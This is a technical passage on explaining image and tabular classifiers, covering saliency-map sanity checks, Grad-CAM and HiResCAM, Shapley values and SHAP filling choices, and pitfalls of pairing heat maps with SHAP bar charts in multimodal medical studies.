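Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain why guided backpropagation is so insensitive in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. This method follows the ordinary gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, the resulting map is approximately the input image.

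We can picture the proof by drawing each hidden unit's weights, one per pixel, as an arrow in the same space as the image. The ReLU switches off the units whose arrows point away from the image. Guided backpropagation discards the units with a negative signal and adds up the arrows of the rest. Those arrows are scattered evenly around the direction of the image, so their sideways parts cancel and the sum points along the image. The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative signals, which disrupts this alignment and gives a noisier map.

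Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps as showing which input information the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel, and don't conclude that they are worthless. On that interpretation, the map's values are not contributions to the model's score, so they aren't comparable with the bars of an attribution chart.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The result of the test depends on the images. If a picture shows only a digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. We then learn little about the method from two similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, removed this problem by adding a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the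 correct object for each network, and both maps differed from the random network's, so the method passed the test on this task. A close-up of a mole is more like the original digits, because it shows one centred object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is that random noise scores well. SSIM partly measures whether two maps are bright and dark in the same places, and random noise has no consistent match with any other map. A method that produced new random noise for every image would therefore get close to the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

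The second problem is that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. Randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should be blank on the map before and after the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

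The same problem would arise in a model that also uses a table. If the score is 2*z* + *t*, where *z* comes from the image and *t* from the table, randomising the table encoder changes the score but not the effect of any pixel. A faithful heat map would not change, and a careless tester would wrongly conclude that it does not reflect the model.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which replaces regions of an image with blurred patches and checks whether the regions with high attributions affect the output most. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test, but worse than both in the randomisation test. Occlusion tests have their own weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend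 on the model's weights, but they advise against using the randomisation test to rank methods.

The result also depends on how the test is run. Binder and colleagues point to later work in which Integrated Gradients passed once the testers kept the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised and stayed there, so the remaining steps added little. Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports large changes in its own heat maps after randomisation.

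Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation test and still fail on the masked network because the test only checks whether a heat map depends on the network. Randomising the top layers gives each feature map a new weight, which changes the heat map. But each weight still applies to every cell of its feature map, so the heat map can highlight cells that the network ignores.

Passing this test rules out only one fault. HiResCAM gets a perfect score for leaving the unseen region blank, but a completely blank map would get the same score. To show that a map is faithful, a researcher needs at least one test for regions the map marks in error and another for regions it misses.

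### Data that follow a known rule

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested directly for missing information, replacing images with short rows of numbers whose correct label follows from a logical formula. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and their XOR gate if exactly one is. Most of the datasets also include inputs that do not affect the label.

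The formula determines which inputs an explanation must include. If a two-input AND gate, such as the joint term *L* × *A* in the toy melanoma model, is true, both inputs are necessary. If both inputs are false, either one is enough to establish that the gate is false, but occlusion would give both of them 0, the same value as an input that the model ignores.

Schwenke and Atzmueller built 21 datasets and compared 14 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. They used small convolutional networks and small transformers, the attention-based design behind language models. They trained 404,880 networks, most of them to check explanations of other networks. Their main results come from networks that classified every test case correctly, so a bad attribution could not be due to a wrong classification.

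Their central measure is the percentage of cases in which a necessary input ranks below the highest-ranked irrelevant one. This is lenient because it depends only on the order of the inputs, not on their exact values. For each method, they also chose whichever treatment of negative values gave the best result. In their earlier experiments with the same framework, every method missed necessary information in some scenarios, and the larger study supports that finding. Many methods did worse when the answer required several inputs together than when one was enough.

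The earlier experiments also exposed a problem with a popular way of checking explanations, which is to delete the inputs with low attributions and train a new network on the rest. The pattern of deletions can reveal the label, so the new network may perform well even if the attributions did not pick out the right inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that all the methods they examined leaked information in this way to some extent.

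These tests give firmer ground truth than photographs, but it is not perfect. A network can classify every case correctly even if its score changes with an irrelevant input, as long as the score never crosses the boundary between the classes. An attribution for that input would then be faithful to the score but an error under the formula. Schwenke and Atzmueller noticed that random forests also gave the irrelevant inputs fairly high importance on the smaller datasets, and they acknowledge that this could limit the evaluation of the neural networks. It is also uncertain how well results from a handful of true-or-false inputs apply to millions of pixels.

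### Agreement with a doctor's outline

In medicine, researchers more often compare the heat map with a doctor's outline of the abnormality. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both the outline and the highlighted region divided by the area inside either. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

On the toy melanoma model's 2 × 2 grid, a dermatologist would outline only the lesion's cell. A faithful map also highlights the ruler's cell, so its IoU with the outline is 0.5, while a map that left out the ruler would have an IoU of 1. The outline records where a doctor would look, so agreement with it measures plausibility.

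Draelos and Carin observed this conflict in two real networks, using photographs of everyday objects. HiResCAM is provably exact for both networks and Grad-CAM is not, yet Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines of the objects better. On one network, Grad-CAM's average IoU with the outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. The other network gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Crowd workers who were shown 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most kinds of object.

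An inaccurate heat map can make a good network appear to rely on the wrong part of an image. In chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found cases in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall as the basis for a lung finding, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference outlines, but its overlap with them was about a quarter lower than the second group's on average, and the gap was widest for lung lesions. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated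 shapes, which is unsurprising for a grid of 14 × 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

High accuracy did not ensure that the heat map overlapped well with the radiologists' outline. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues state that such a result has several possible explanations. The network may have used something outside the outline, and the map may have shown this correctly. Or the network may have used the right region, and the map may have misplaced it. Both may also have been wrong. The overlap is low in all three cases, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. High overlap is ambiguous too, because a method that always highlighted the most conspicuous object would often match the outline, whatever the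 network did.

Studies of new medical models continue to report that heat maps agree with doctors' judgements. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the rating does not cover wrong predictions, when a doctor would most need a warning. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. Radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps, but they had already read the same scans once without them, which may account for some of the gain. Even if the maps did improve accuracy, a map can help doctors find tumours without reflecting how the network reached its answer.

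Outlines are more useful for judging the network, once there is independent reason to trust the map. Since HiResCAM is exact for the two networks that Draelos and Carin tested, they could take its low overlap with the outlines as a sign that the networks partly used backgrounds and accompanying objects. But overlap can also be low because a network uses only part of an object. If it recognises a dog from its face alone, the map will leave most of the dog unmarked.

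## Attributing a prediction to the columns of a table

Each input in a table has a name, and a table has far fewer inputs than an image, so a method can test them in combination as well as one at a time. The result is usually a bar chart of Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula for these values in 1953 to divide a team's payoff among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's score is the payoff.

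### The formula

Occlusion removes one feature and keeps all the others. The Shapley method starts from the reference values and replaces them one by one with the patient's own, measuring how much the score changes each time. That change can depend on which features have already been replaced, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

The worked classifier has three features and therefore six orders. With all references at 0, the score starts at −2 and ends at 2:

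| Order of adding | *L* adds | *R* adds | *A* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, *R*, *A* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| *L*, *A*, *R* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| *R*, *L*, *A* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| *R*, *A*, *L* | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *A*, *L*, *R* | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *A*, *R*, *L* | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The irregular border gets 2.0, the ruler 0.5 and age 1.5, which add up to the full difference of 4.

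The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in the set *S* have the patient's values and the rest have their reference values. With *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins *S*. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For age, the possible sets are the empty set, {*L*}, {*R*} and {*L*, *R*}, so

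φ_A = ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × 2 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 1.5

Age by itself contributes only 1.0 in the toy model. The other 0.5 is half of the point from the joint term *L* × *A*. Whichever of the two features comes second adds that point, and each comes second in half of the orders. The bar labelled "age" therefore depends partly on the image. If the same patient had a regular border, the bar would shrink from 1.5 to 1.0, although nothing in the table had changed.

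### The axioms

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four requirements, or axioms. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, describe what each one means for an explanation:

- Efficiency: the attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. This is the same property as completeness in Integrated Gradients.
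- Symmetry: two features must get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
- Dummy player: a feature that adds nothing to any set must get 0.
- Linearity: if a model's score is the sum of two simpler scores, a feature's attribution must be the sum of its attributions for those two scores.

These requirements are enough to work out the toy attributions. Linearity lets us treat each term of the score as a separate model. In the term 1.5*L*, the ruler and age are dummies, so the border gets all 1.5. The ruler gets 0.5 from its own term, and age gets 1.0. In the joint term, the border and age play identical roles, so they must get 0.5 each. Sarpong and Commey explain that the general proof works the same way, because any *v* is a sum of terms that each contribute only when every feature in some group is present.

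The formula's uniqueness is a reason to use it only if one accepts the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider efficiency and a version of the dummy axiom too restrictive. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method satisfying linearity, a continuity condition and these two axioms stays close to a gradient multiplied by the change in the input. They suggest that such methods may therefore share the known faults of that product. Their own framework keeps only linearity.

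### Estimating the values from a background sample

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which measures contributions relative to the model's average output because real columns have no natural zero. The software estimates that average from a background sample of rows, usually drawn from the training data.

To estimate *v*(*S*), SHAP keeps the patient's values for the columns in *S* and fills in the others from each background row in turn. It runs the model on each mixed row and averages the outputs. Suppose that 40 of 100 background patients are over 60. If the toy patient's border and ruler stay at 1 and age comes from the background, the score is 2 for those 40 patients and 0 for the other 60, so the average is 0.8. An all-zero reference would give 0 instead, so the bars depend on the choice of background.

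The number of sets is a second difficulty, because it doubles with every column. Seven columns give 128 sets, and 30 give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a random selection of sets and fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per column as its estimated Shapley value. Very small and very large sets count most in the fit, because a single column's effect is clearest in them. With seven columns, a set of one has ten times the weight of a set of three. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights give the exact Shapley values if the fit includes every set. For models built from decision trees, the software has a faster, exact algorithm.

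Both kinds of sampling introduce noise. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly drew background samples from a database of hospital records. The SHAP values and the ranking of the variables changed between samples, but less with larger samples. The ranking was more stable for the most and least important variables than for those in between. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows for tree models.

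Published bar charts often don't show this noise. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* that researchers typically compute Shapley values as single numbers, so a difference between two of them may not be statistically meaningful. They propose intervals for the contributions of whole modalities. For columns, a simple check is to recompute the chart with several background samples and see which differences remain.

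### Score or probability

The same calculation can explain the probability instead of the score, but the numbers come out differently. For the patient in the worked classifier:

| Feature | Share of the score | Share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 2.0 (50%) | 0.40 (52%) |
| Ruler | 0.5 (12.5%) | 0.08 (11%) |
| Over 60 | 1.5 (37.5%) | 0.28 (37%) |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.76 |

The ruler adds 0.5 to the score in whatever order the features enter, but the amount it adds to the probability depends on the score before the ruler enters. Its effect on the probability therefore depends on the border and on age, although the formula has no interaction between the ruler and either of them.

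The percentages are similar here, but they can differ much more when the model is nearly certain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two cues support the same answer. Removing one might lower the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so a chart of probabilities makes both cues look minor. In tests on language models that choose among fixed answers, explaining log odds was better than explaining probabilities at detecting pairs of cues where either cue alone was enough, but worse at detecting pairs where both were necessary. It had no consistent benefit on ordinary text.

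The order of importance can also depend on whether the score or the probability is being explained. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to rank the words and word fragments of a prompt by their influence on a model's output. The rankings for the output's score and for its probability had a correlation of only 0.62.

Probability and log odds both have drawbacks as scales. Aas and colleagues point out that adding some of the bars for a probability can give a total below 0 or above 1, and that few people can interpret a contribution in log odds. They call the choice of scale "more a practical than a mathematical question".

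Shapley values also depend on whether scores are averaged over the background rows before or after they are converted to probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows this with two rows that have scores of 0 and 4. Their average score is 2. The probabilities for these scores are 0.50 and 0.98, and their average, 0.74, corresponds to a score of 1.05.

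A chart should therefore state its unit, especially since the software's default unit depends on the type of model. According to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer gives attributions in log odds for a binary XGBoost classifier but in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest.

### How to fill in a correlated column

Copying missing values from random background rows ignores the relationships between columns, so a mixed row might describe a 30-year-old who has been retired for 20 years. The alternative is to fill in missing columns conditionally, using only values that are plausible given the known columns.

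Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but used independent filling as an easier approximation. Aas and colleagues warned that this approximation could give very wrong explanations when columns are correlated, and developed better ways to estimate the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that independent filling was the right definition.

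Janzing and colleagues use an example with two yes-or-no columns that always agree, here called "over 60" and "retired". Half of all patients are both and half are neither. The model uses only the "over 60" column and gives a score of 1 to anyone over 60 and 0 to everyone else. A retired patient over 60 therefore scores 0.5 above the average.

With independent filling, age gets 0.5 and retirement gets 0. With conditional filling, knowing that the patient is retired implies that they are over 60, so the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. Whichever column comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.25. The retirement bar is therefore as long as the age bar, even though the model doesn't use the retirement column.

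This result doesn't violate the dummy axiom, although it seems to, because the axiom applies to *v*, and conditional filling makes *v* depend on both columns. But a person reading the chart wants to know about the model. Janzing and colleagues' best argument is that we should separate a fact about a patient from the number someone enters into the program. If a clerk changed only the retirement entry, the output would stay the same, even though age and retirement are correlated among patients.

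Their experiments support this position less strongly. They used linear models and defined a column's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Independent filling came closer to this standard, but in a linear model the standard is the formula for independent filling.

Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test on loan applications. They ranked the columns for each applicant by Shapley value, once using independent filling and once using conditional filling, then replaced up to ten of the applicant's values with column averages, starting with the top-ranked column. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling, because conditional filling had spread credit to columns that the model barely used, and changing those had little effect.

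The argument for conditional filling is that independent filling makes attributions depend on how a model scores impossible patients. Suppose a second model gives the same scores as the first, plus 4 extra points for anyone who is over 60 and not retired. No such patient exists, so the two models agree on every real patient. But independent filling creates rows with this combination, so the extra points change its attributions. For the same retired patient, it now gives 1.5 to age and −1 to retirement, while conditional filling still gives 0.25 to each.

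Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that this is a serious problem for neural networks, which can behave erratically on inputs far from their training data. They tested the filling methods on a task with a known answer. Each artificial case had 20 readings, and in the outliers the first five contradicted the other 15. A detector found every outlier, so a good explanation should have given those five readings the largest attributions. Explanations that used independent filling failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the readings had very little noise and in two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

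Independent filling can also hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions as the old one in 98.5% of cases, but with independent filling its average attribution for sex was zero. Conditional filling gave similar attribution charts for both networks. The zero is correct in that the new network no longer responds to the sex column, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the treatment of men and women had changed.

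Conditional filling requires an estimate of how all the columns depend on one another, and errors in that estimate affect the bars. The chart also depends on which columns the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which their mortality model did not use, the bars for the other columns became shorter. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both approaches have serious problems.

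On real data, the choice of filling method can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower a prediction. Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under conditional filling was the one that lowered it the most under the original Kernel SHAP. The true Shapley values were unknown, so this case cannot show which result was right.

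The two versions agree when the columns are independent. Otherwise, independent filling is better for testing whether a model relies on a column, because it changes that column and leaves the rest alone. Its result may depend on patients who could never exist, so an analyst should check how many of the mixed rows are plausible. Conditional filling is better for measuring what a column indicates about the likely prediction, including through other columns. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and compares both versions on US census data. A similar problem arises when a column repeats something visible in the image.

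### What a bar means

A positive bar means that, averaged over all orders, the patient's value in that column raised the model's output above the starting point. It does not mean that a higher value always raises the score. In a linear model with independent filling, the bar is the column's coefficient times the patient's distance from the background average. If the score rises by 0.05 per year of age and the average age is 60, a 70-year-old gets a bar of 0.5 and a 50-year-old gets −0.5. A 60-year-old gets 0, even if the model relies heavily on age.

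The length of a bar is also not the amount by which the score would change if we altered the column. Age has a bar of 1.5 in the worked classifier, but changing age to 0 would not lower any patient's score by 1.5. It would lower the score by 2 for this patient and by 1 for a patient with a regular border.

Even the sign of a bar can mislead when the effect of one column depends on another. Suppose being over 60 added 3 points for patients with a regular border and subtracted 1 for those with an irregular border. A patient over 60 with an irregular border would get a bar of +1 for age, the average of the two effects, but replacing this patient's age with the reference would raise the score by 1. If the two effects were +1 and −1, the bar would be 0 even though the model used age in both situations.

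Rankings of attributions are often safer to use than their exact sizes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical values into ranges, which left the models' accuracy unchanged. The three most important features stayed the same, but Kernel SHAP's attributions shifted by up to 59 times its own sampling noise, so a reader comparing the size of age's contribution with that of occupation could have reached a different conclusion.

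Even with independent filling, a bar describes a column's effect on the classifier's output, not on the disease. Janzing and colleagues' argument is causal only in the sense that a program's inputs cause its output, and it assumes nothing about what causes what in patients. In Chen and colleagues' loan test, replacing an applicant's values lowered the predicted risk of default, but changing the values on a form would not make the applicant better able to repay.

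In medicine, the bar can even point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. Suppose a model predicts death from the intensity of treatment and has no column for how ill the patient is. Sicker patients get more intensive treatment and die more often, so intensive treatment gets a positive bar even if it lowers every patient's risk. The model and its background sample are not enough to estimate the effect of treatment, which would require a trial, or assumptions about how doctors chose the treatment and what else affected survival.

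## A heat map and a bar chart side by side

The most common way to explain a model that uses an image and a table is to run Grad-CAM on the image and SHAP on the table. *SMILE* (2026) describes an earlier skin-lesion study that did this. Researchers have since used the same pair of methods, or close variants, for breast cancer, knee osteoarthritis, diabetic foot disease and Alzheimer's disease. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), notes that standard benchmarks for explaining multimodal models are still underdeveloped. Researchers therefore have no agreed way to check whether the heat map and the bar chart together explain a decision.

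### What the two pictures must share

A heat map and a bar chart can explain the same decision only if they come from the same trained model, explain the same output and describe the same patient. To compare an image region with a table column, we also need numbers in the same unit, measured from compatible reference values.

Brima and colleagues describe earlier work on Alzheimer's disease by Khalid and colleagues, who trained separate classifiers on brain scans and clinical symptoms, then applied Grad-CAM to the first and SHAP to the second. The heat map and the bar chart therefore explain different predictions, which might disagree.

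A model with several classes gives each class a score, and a table column can raise one score while lowering another. A heat map for "Alzheimer's disease" therefore doesn't belong beside a bar chart for "mild cognitive impairment". A heat map and a bar chart also don't match if one explains the score and the other explains the probability.

The patient can differ too. *Multimodal Fusion of Histopathology Images and Electronic Health Records* (2026) combines tissue images from one public dataset, BreCaHAD, with hospital records from another, MIMIC-IV, and reports aligning them by patient identifier "wherever possible". If an image and a record have no match, the heat map and the bar chart describe different people.

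The numbers in a heat map and a bar chart may not be comparable, even when both explain the same model's output for the same patient. In the worked classifier, the rescaled Grad-CAM map has unitless values of 1 at the lesion and 0.2 at the ruler. Running SHAP on the table, with the photograph fixed and 0 as the reference for age, gives age a bar of 2.0 in units of score. Comparing this 2.0 with the lesion's 1 would wrongly suggest that age is twice as important, since the lesion's value was 2.5 before rescaling.

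Even with the rescaling undone, the values in the two pictures can't be added because they use different references. The map's values of 2.5 and 0.5 apply to a patient over 60, and the bar's value of 2.0 applies to a patient with an irregular border. They add up to 5, but this patient's score is only 4 points higher than that of a patient with none of the features. The joint term *L* × *A* contributes 1 point, and both pictures include all of it, so the sum counts it twice.

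### A table branch cut out of its model

In *Multimodal model integrating ultrasound and demographic data*, Kiso, Okada and colleagues (2026) diagnosed knee osteoarthritis from ultrasound images and the patient's age, sex and body mass index. They had data on 491 knees, 318 with osteoarthritis, and trained eleven network designs, each with and without the tabular data.

Their models use the table in two ways. If *x* is the list of image features and *y* the list of table values, the fusion step is

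*g* = σ(*Wy* + *b*), *x*′ = *x* ⊙ *g*, *f* = [*x*′; *y*]

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model computes a gate *g* from the table and uses it to scale each image feature. It then joins the scaled features to the table values.

To explain the table's contribution, Kiso and colleagues extracted the branch for the numerical inputs from the trained model, rebuilt it separately and ran SHAP on it for 50 knees, with 100 others as the background. The rebuilt branch contains no image features, so the gate has nothing to multiply. Suppose an image feature is 4 and the gate is 0.5 for younger patients and 0.75 for older ones. In the full model, being older raises the adjusted feature from 2 to 3. Running SHAP on the table branch alone does not measure that effect.

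The average SHAP values were close to zero for all three columns. For age, they ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0053 across the eleven designs. Kiso and colleagues concluded that the models relied mainly on the image, but they averaged the values with their signs, so positive and negative values cancelled. Suppose being over 60 adds 1 point to a score and 40 of 100 patients are over 60. With all 100 patients as the background, the 40 each get a value of 0.6 and the other 60 each get −0.4. The average is 0, although age changes the score by 1 point. If the signs are ignored, the average is 0.48.

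This cancellation is expected whenever the explained patients resemble the background. Each patient's bars add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output for the background, and over many such patients those differences average to about zero.

It is also unclear whether the heat maps and the bars explain the same model. Kiso and colleagues write that they used Grad-CAM to find the regions behind the predictions of "the image model", which could mean the version trained without the table.

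Their accuracy results are better evidence that the table added little. Only one of the eleven designs, AlexNet, improved significantly with the table, from an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 (*p* = 0.036), and one significant result in eleven comparisons could easily be chance. But the small gain doesn't show that the combined models ignored the table, because a model can use a column without becoming more accurate, for instance when the image already contains the same information.

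### The same pictures from a model that hardly uses the image

Even if a study meets the conditions on model, output and patient, the heat map and bar chart can't show whether the image or the table determined the prediction, because rescaling the heat map removes information about the size of the image's effect.

To see this, we can drop the joint term from the worked classifier and multiply the image's part of the score by a positive number *c*:

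score = *b* + *c*(1.5*L* + 0.5*R*) + 1.0*A*

Here are two versions of this model, applied to the same patient with an irregular border, a ruler in the photograph and an age over 60:

| | *c* = 1, *b* = −2 | *c* = 0.01, *b* = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM before rescaling (lesion, ruler) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.015, 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM after rescaling (lesion, ruler) | 1, 0.33 | 1, 0.33 |
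| Bar for age | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score without the border and the ruler | −1 | 0.98 |

Both models produce the same probability, heat map and bar for the patient, but removing the two image features lowers the score by 2 in one model and by 0.02 in the other.

Multiplying the image's part of the score by a positive number *c*, however small, doesn't change the heat map. Grad-CAM's weights are gradients, so every cell of the map is also multiplied by *c*, and dividing by the largest cell cancels it. The map goes blank only when *c* = 0. The bar for age doesn't change with *c* either, because the image adds the same amount to the score before and after age is included.

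The argument holds even though most real networks are not additive. If a model that depends on the image and one that hardly uses it can produce the same heat map and bar chart, a reader can't tell from those pictures alone which kind of model made the prediction.

Xu and colleagues published Integrated Gradients maps for 32 patients, with a separate colour limit for each map. For one patient with a healthy retina, the maps explain changes of −3.45 and −5.31 in the log odds of two diagnoses, and a change of −0.00026 in the expected disease grade. The last change is almost zero, but its map can be as colourful as the other two because each map has its own colour limit. Xu and colleagues print the three numbers beside the maps and warn that readers can use the colours to compare patterns within a map, but not magnitudes across tasks. When a paper shows only the coloured maps, readers can't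 tell how large the explained changes are.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) makes a related argument, using the example of a model that takes a chest X-ray and a written clinical report as input. The model ignores the X-ray and bases its prediction on the phrase "common cold" in the report. Separate maps of the image and the text can't show whether the model took this shortcut or used both inputs.

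Printing the map's largest value before rescaling would help in the toy model, where 1.5 and 0.015 are clearly different. It is less useful for a network with several non-linear layers after the feature maps, because Grad-CAM's values then don't generally add up to the image's effect on the score. A better check is to replace the whole image, keep the table fixed and measure the change in the score. Methods that measure each input's share start from this check.

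### An Alzheimer's study with two groups of patients

Brima and colleagues' study of Alzheimer's disease meets more of the conditions than the knee study because they trained their fused models as a whole and explained both inputs. The training data came from ADNI, a multi-site research study that supplied 6,479 brain scans with linked clinical records. Brima and colleagues matched each scan to the patient's nearest visit, so the two inputs can come from slightly different dates. They kept each patient's scans together when splitting the data and held back 591 scans for testing.

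They then tested the models, without retraining, on 1,703 scans from OASIS-3, a separate study with mostly healthy participants. In OASIS-3, 78% of the scans came from cognitively normal people, compared with 35% in ADNI. The AUC for each task was:

| Task | Data | Table only | Scan only | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses | ADNI | 0.879 | 0.764 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
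| | OASIS-3 | 0.798 | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.874 |
| Normal or Alzheimer's | ADNI | 0.999 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| | OASIS-3 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.886 |
| Normal or mild impairment | ADNI | 0.903 | 0.754 | 0.886 | 0.864 |
| | OASIS-3 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Mild impairment or Alzheimer's | ADNI | 0.837 | 0.601 | 0.835 | 0.861 |
| | OASIS-3 | 0.791 | 0.567 | 0.788 | 0.806 |

Combining the inputs did not consistently help. Cross-attention was best at separating mild impairment from Alzheimer's disease in both cohorts, but models with a single input did better on several other tasks. On the three-way task, the scan-only model was the weakest on ADNI and the strongest on OASIS-3.

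There is reason for some caution about that reversal. The scan's AUC of 0.910 is higher than any of its results on pairs of diagnoses in OASIS-3, although those results came from separately trained models. Its accuracy on the three-way task was 80.5%, while always answering "normal" would have been right for 78% of the scans.

For the table, Brima and colleagues compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients. The two methods ranked the columns in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on ADNI and 0.96 on OASIS-3. They call the OASIS-3 rankings identical, which would require a correlation of 1. Both methods ranked the Mini-Mental State Examination first in both datasets. For each diagnosis, the order of the other columns varied between the datasets.

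This agreement makes it unlikely that the overall ranking is a quirk of one method. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is faithful, because the methods share several axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result also suggests that the two methods should produce similar results whenever a model is nearly linear. Both rankings cover only the table, so they don't show how much the model relied on the scan.

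The bars differed between the two fusion methods even though both models made the same predictions for the three ADNI patients shown. Some of the difference may come from training rather than the fusion design. Two networks with the same design can learn different solutions if they start from different random weights, so a fair comparison would train each design several times. Brima and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test patients, which doesn't measure this variation.

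There is less evidence on the heat maps. Brima and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. In a test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, both methods highlighted image regions that a masked network could not use. Brima and colleagues showed maps for one example patient per diagnosis in each group, and they acknowledge that this doesn't measure how stable the maps are across a group.

The models also misclassified many of these examples. On ADNI, the scan-only model classified all three patients as normal, while both fused models correctly classified the patients with mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease but misclassified the normal one. On OASIS-3, both fused models classified all three patients as having Alzheimer's disease. If each map explains the predicted class, as the bars do, maps from models that disagree explain different outputs. We would expect these maps to differ even if the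 models used the same parts of the brain.

### Attention with only one thing to attend to

In Brima and colleagues' version of cross-attention, the image attends to a single vector for the whole table, so the attention weight is always 1, whatever the scan contains. Cross-attention therefore can't make the bars differ by picking out the columns that matter for a particular scan.

The next step normalises the sum of the image and table vectors by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their spread. A scan whose image vector has a larger spread can therefore shrink the table's part of the sum, but it shrinks every entry of that part by the same factor. Any effect that singles out a column for a particular scan must arise in later layers, which the concatenation model also has.

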